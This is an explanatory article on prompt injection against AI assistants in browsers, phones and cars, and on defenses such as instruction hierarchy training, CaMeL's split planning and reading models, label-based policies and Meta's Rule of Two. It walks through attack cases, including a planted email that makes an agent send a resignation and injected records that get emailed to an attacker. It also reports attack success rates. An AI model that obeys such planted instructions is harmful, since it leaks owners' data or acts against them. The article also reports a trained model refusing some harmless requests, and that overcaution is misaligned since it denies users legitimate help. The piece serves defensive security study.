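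An attacker can reword a payload endlessly, so if the premises hold, a maker can never be sure that every version will fail.

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) accepted the first two premises and concluded that there may never be a complete fix. He describes detectors, special training and markers around data as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. Websites suffered a decade of break-ins before protection against SQL injection became normal, and he fears the same will happen with AI products. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may be a poor use of a language model.

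Two weeks later OpenAI expressed a similar view about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but OpenAI expects that finding and fixing weaknesses faster will keep reducing the danger.

Later statements put more weight on limiting the damage. In March, OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) advised developers to design agents assuming that some attacks will succeed. In May, six security agencies from five countries, including the NCSC, recommended using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In June, Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", as Poireault (2026)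 reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

### Objections to the premises

A single model processes all its input as one sequence, but an assistant can contain several models. Its maker could give the owner's request to one model and a stranger's message to another that has no tools.

Against the premise about enforcement, one can object that a strong enough tendency may be nearly as good as a rule. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, tried to strengthen the tendency with markers. For each request, their software picks a random pair of separators from a list, puts the outside text between them and tells the model to ignore any instructions there. An attacker who guesses the pair can fake the end of the outside text. They estimate the chance of a successful attack as

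1/n + ((n − 1)/n) · p

where n is the number of pairs and p is the average chance that the attack works despite a wrong guess. With 100 pairs and p = 5%, the result is 5.95%. A million pairs would still leave it at about 5%, because a longer list only makes guessing harder and doesn't change how the model treats text inside the separators.

In tests with 1,200 attacks, the success rate was below 2% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but 4.28% for DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17% for a Llama 3 model. The attacks came from a fixed collection and the models are old, so these results are weak evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed today.

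OpenAI's objection is more ambitious, since it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person does. People also take in orders and information through the same eyes and ears, and companies still trust them with money. But companies also guard against their workers' mistakes. In OpenAI's own comparison, a customer service worker will sometimes fall for a lie, so the company's software limits the refunds the worker can give.

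An assistant doesn't always have to act on what it reads. An owner who wants a summary of her messages doesn't need the assistant to follow any instructions in them. Even when she does want an action, she can often choose it herself and have the assistant take only a detail, such as an address, from the outside text. Acting on outside text is hardest to avoid in requests like "Pay this bill as the letter says".

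The argument therefore works well against an assistant in which one model reads everything and can call any tool at any time, but it doesn't show that an attacker who misleads a model must get what he wants. According to the headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the admission casts doubt on the vision of AI agents, but whether it does depends on how much freedom the agents need.

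### Training a model to rank its sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank instructions by their source. The operator's instructions came first, then the user's, then any found in text returned by tools. The model learned to ignore a lower-ranked instruction that conflicted with a higher one.

For injected text, the training target was the answer the model should have given if the injection had not been there. In simplified form, training looks for the weights that give the lowest value of

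−log P(a | u ‖ t ‖ j)

Here u is the user's request, t is the genuine tool result, j is the injected instruction and a is the right answer given only u and t. The trained model resisted attacks better, including some kinds that were not in its training data, but it refused some harmless requests.

Ranking helps less against delayed tool invocation, because the owner's "thanks" comes from a highly ranked source.

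OpenAI trained a language model to attack its Atlas agent so that it could find weaknesses before outsiders do. The attacking model writes an injection, and a simulator shows how the agent would reason and act after reading it. The model revises the injection several times before it produces a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that worked. In one of these attacks, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

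OpenAI gives no attack success rates from before and after this training. According to OpenAI, most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing. It was written like ordinary office correspondence.

### One phone request through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, introduces CaMeL, a system that enforces limits through ordinary software around the models. CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between two models. One model decides what to do without ever reading outside text, and a second model, which has no tools, reads that text.

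Suppose a phone owner says, "Text my sister the address of the restaurant Anna suggested." CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planning model receives the request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program: find Anna's message, extract the address, look up the sister's number and send her the address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches Anna's message and labels it with its source and the people who may read it. The planning model doesn't receive the message.
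3. The reading model gets the message and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address as a value and gives it the message's labels.
4. Before the text goes out, the interpreter checks the labels against the maker's policy. If the policy allows it, the phone sends the text.

Suppose Anna's message contains an injected request for the owner's photos. The planning model has already written the program, which has no step for photos, and the reading model can't open the photo library. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that an injection in the reading model can't pass instructions to the planning model and can only change the value the reading model returns.

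That value can still do harm. The reading model might return a phishing link instead of an address, and the program would send it to the sister. The labels are there to catch such cases. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe a simple version of the labels with two marks, U for untrusted and S for secret. A value z that a program computes from x and y gets the marks of both:

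label(z) = label(x) ∪ label(y)

If the program combined the address from Anna's message with the owner's diary, the result would be both untrusted and secret. A policy could then stop the assistant from sending the result to anyone outside the household, even if the text looked harmless.

The policy also affects how annoying the assistant is to use. Anna wrote her message to the owner, so a strict policy would require approval before any part of it went to the sister. Under a looser policy, the owner's request would count as permission.

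Outside text can still influence which part of a plan runs. If the owner says, "Cancel the table if Anna can't come", a false message from Anna can lead the assistant to cancel it. The message can't make the assistant do anything that the plan doesn't allow.

### What the fixed plan costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. When Garby and colleagues reran it on the benchmark's banking tasks with the policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but finished only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as without the checks.

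Much of the protection came from the plan alone. Garby and colleagues counted 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, and in 97 of them the attack needed a tool or file that the plan would never use. The labels matter in the other 47, for example when the user wants to send money and the attack tries to change the recipient.

With the checks off, an attack unexpectedly got past the fixed plan in two trials. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, so the planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever instructions the file contained. This let the file's author regain control of the tools.

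Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI that always checks labels but lets the plan explicitly accept a particular piece of untrusted data. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks on. Only two of 1,296 attacked runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without the option to accept untrusted data, the agent would have blocked this attack but could not have done the genuine task.

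They also proved that programs in their system can't leak labelled data as long as they don't use that option. The proof assumes that the developer has labelled every source correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. Nobody had proved this for CaMeL, and they found that its labels don't always record when a program reveals a secret by skipping a step.

A fixed plan works better for a request like texting someone an address than for operating an app through its screen. The planning model needs the format of a tool's output in advance, but an agent using an unfamiliar app often has to see one screen before it can choose its next action.

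### When one assistant gives work to another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but an assistant like Gemini has an orchestrator that passes work to specialised agents. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. In their example, a user asks the assistant to summarise job applicants' records and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetches the records, which contain a planted instruction, and the orchestrator puts the summary into its request to a second agent. The second agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emails the records to the attacker.

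Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request to another agent into two parts. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instructions in one part and can use the values in the other without reading them. The interpreter rejects any instruction that includes text from a tool.

They tested both designs on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attacked tasks for each model. The table gives the attack success rates:

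| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Flash Lite's low rate without CaMeL may reflect limited ability rather than resistance to attacks, since it completed only 27.8% of the harmless tasks. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. But the attacks came from a fixed benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite other research in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model tested.

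On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. These tests ran without policy checks, which accounted for much of the loss in the banking tests. Still, the results suggest that a fixed plan reduces task completion less as models get better at writing programs.

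### Meta's Rule of Two in a car

Makers can also limit the damage by leaving out a capability. In October 2025 Meta proposed the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes input that an outsider could have written.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

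If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or the maker should have another reliable way to check its actions.

A car assistant that reads messages, knows the driver's location and can send data has all three properties. A stranger's message could make it send him the driver's location. That attack requires all three properties, and the table shows what would happen if a carmaker removed one of them. The examples are illustrative and do not come from Meta.

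| What the carmaker removes | What the driver could still do | What a payload could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Outside messages | Send her location to her family by voice | Act through another source, such as a web page or an old note in memory |
| Private data | Hear a traffic notice and ask for a new route | Choose a bad route |
| Sending data and operating the car | Hear her messages and ask how far it is to home | Give her a false warning |

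Removing private data means blocking access to the driver's messages and contacts as well as her location. A web search also counts as sending data, since the assistant could put her location in the search terms.

The carmaker could keep all three properties but split them across sessions. The assistant could read messages in one session and send the location in a new one that contains none of their text. But if it saved a note from a message and loaded it in the new session, the outside text would be back in the context, so the note would have to keep a label naming its source.

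The rule is most useful against data theft, but two of the properties can be enough for other kinds of harm. For example, a message can make the car open its windows without using any private data. Meta proposed the rule as a guide for designers and didn't measure how many attacks it would prevent.

### Limits in the products people use

The limits in today's products are mostly simpler than CaMeL. The table compares several of them:

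| Limit | Example | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Atlas asks before it buys something or sends an email; Gemini asks before some sensitive actions | A careless or mistaken "yes" |
| Check on outgoing data | ChatGPT blocks some links that would carry data from the conversation, or shows the user the data and asks | False or manipulative content on a web page |
| Missing tool | Tesla's list of new Grok functions includes climate control but not door locks | Misuse of the tools Grok does have |
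| Lock while driving | Some Tesla voice commands work only in Park | Anything the car allows on the road |
| Switch for the owner | Gemini users can disconnect the Utilities app | Attacks through apps that stay connected |

OpenAI says its check on outgoing data, Safe Url, is meant only to stop the agent from quietly leaking the user's data through a web address. The check doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy.

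In December 2025 Google described limits on the agent in its Chrome browser. A separate model that doesn't read the web page compares each proposed action with the user's request, and the browser restricts the sites the agent can read or act on during a task.

Apps offer actions to Siri through Apple's App Intents system, which lets developers require an unlocked phone or a confirmation before an action runs. Each developer decides which actions need this, so the protection can vary between apps.

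Carmakers introduced many of their locks on car functions to prevent distraction and accidents, but these locks can also stop an injected command. The car's software checks whether the car is in Park, and no wording in a message can change the result. BMW and Mercedes-Benz don't publish the conditions for each function, so outsiders can't easily tell which functions they lock, or when.

Phone permissions give only partial protection. An Android app needs the owner's permission to use the camera, but Android doesn't check whether the owner meant to open the app, which is why the Zoom attack in the calendar study worked. An agent that works through Android's accessibility service has even broader access, because the service can read the screen and press buttons in most apps.

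Nobody appears to have published attack success rates for a phone or car assistant with and without these limits, so the best evidence is indirect. Software that kept a screen-operating agent out of Android's settings during unrelated tasks would have stopped eight of the nine attacks that Deivasigamani and colleagues tried, regardless of the payload's wording. But a maker would have to work out the right restrictions for thousands of tasks.

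### How often to ask the owner

Confirmations are easy to add, but an owner who had to confirm every action would soon stop reading the questions. At 20 actions a day, the owner would answer 7,300 questions a year, perhaps without a single attack among them. The study of computer agents that found users switching to automatic approval suggests that this worry is realistic. Even a single question can fail, as the false consent in Gemini's voice mode shows.

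Labels could reduce the number of questions by letting the assistant ask only when outside text had influenced an action and the owner couldn't easily undo it. If 2% of actions met both conditions, she would get 146 questions a year, or about three a week, which she might read. Garby and colleagues mention a similar proposal from the developers of another system, TypeGuard, who suggest asking the user when a task needs something that a secure policy would forbid. TypeGuard completed 15 of 21 workplace chat tasks without its policies and only 8 with them.

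The owner can reduce the risk herself by making narrower requests. OpenAI advises against telling an agent to review all her email and do whatever is necessary, and recommends keeping it logged out of websites when the task doesn't need an account. The advice is sensible, but following it means giving up some of the convenience that made the assistant attractive.

Security agencies would accept that loss. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC considers an agent unready for use if its operator can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. That standard is reasonable for a company that can keep using its old procedures. But a driver whose assistant refuses to answer a message may pick up her phone and type, which could be more dangerous than the attack.

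A carmaker could let the assistant choose only from four fixed replies, such as "I'm driving" or "I'll call you later", and send the reply only to the person who wrote the message. An injected command might trigger the wrong reply, but it couldn't add the driver's location. The choice between four replies can convey at most two bits, so an attacker would need many messages to learn much. Drivers couldn't dictate an answer on the road, but they could still do so once parked.
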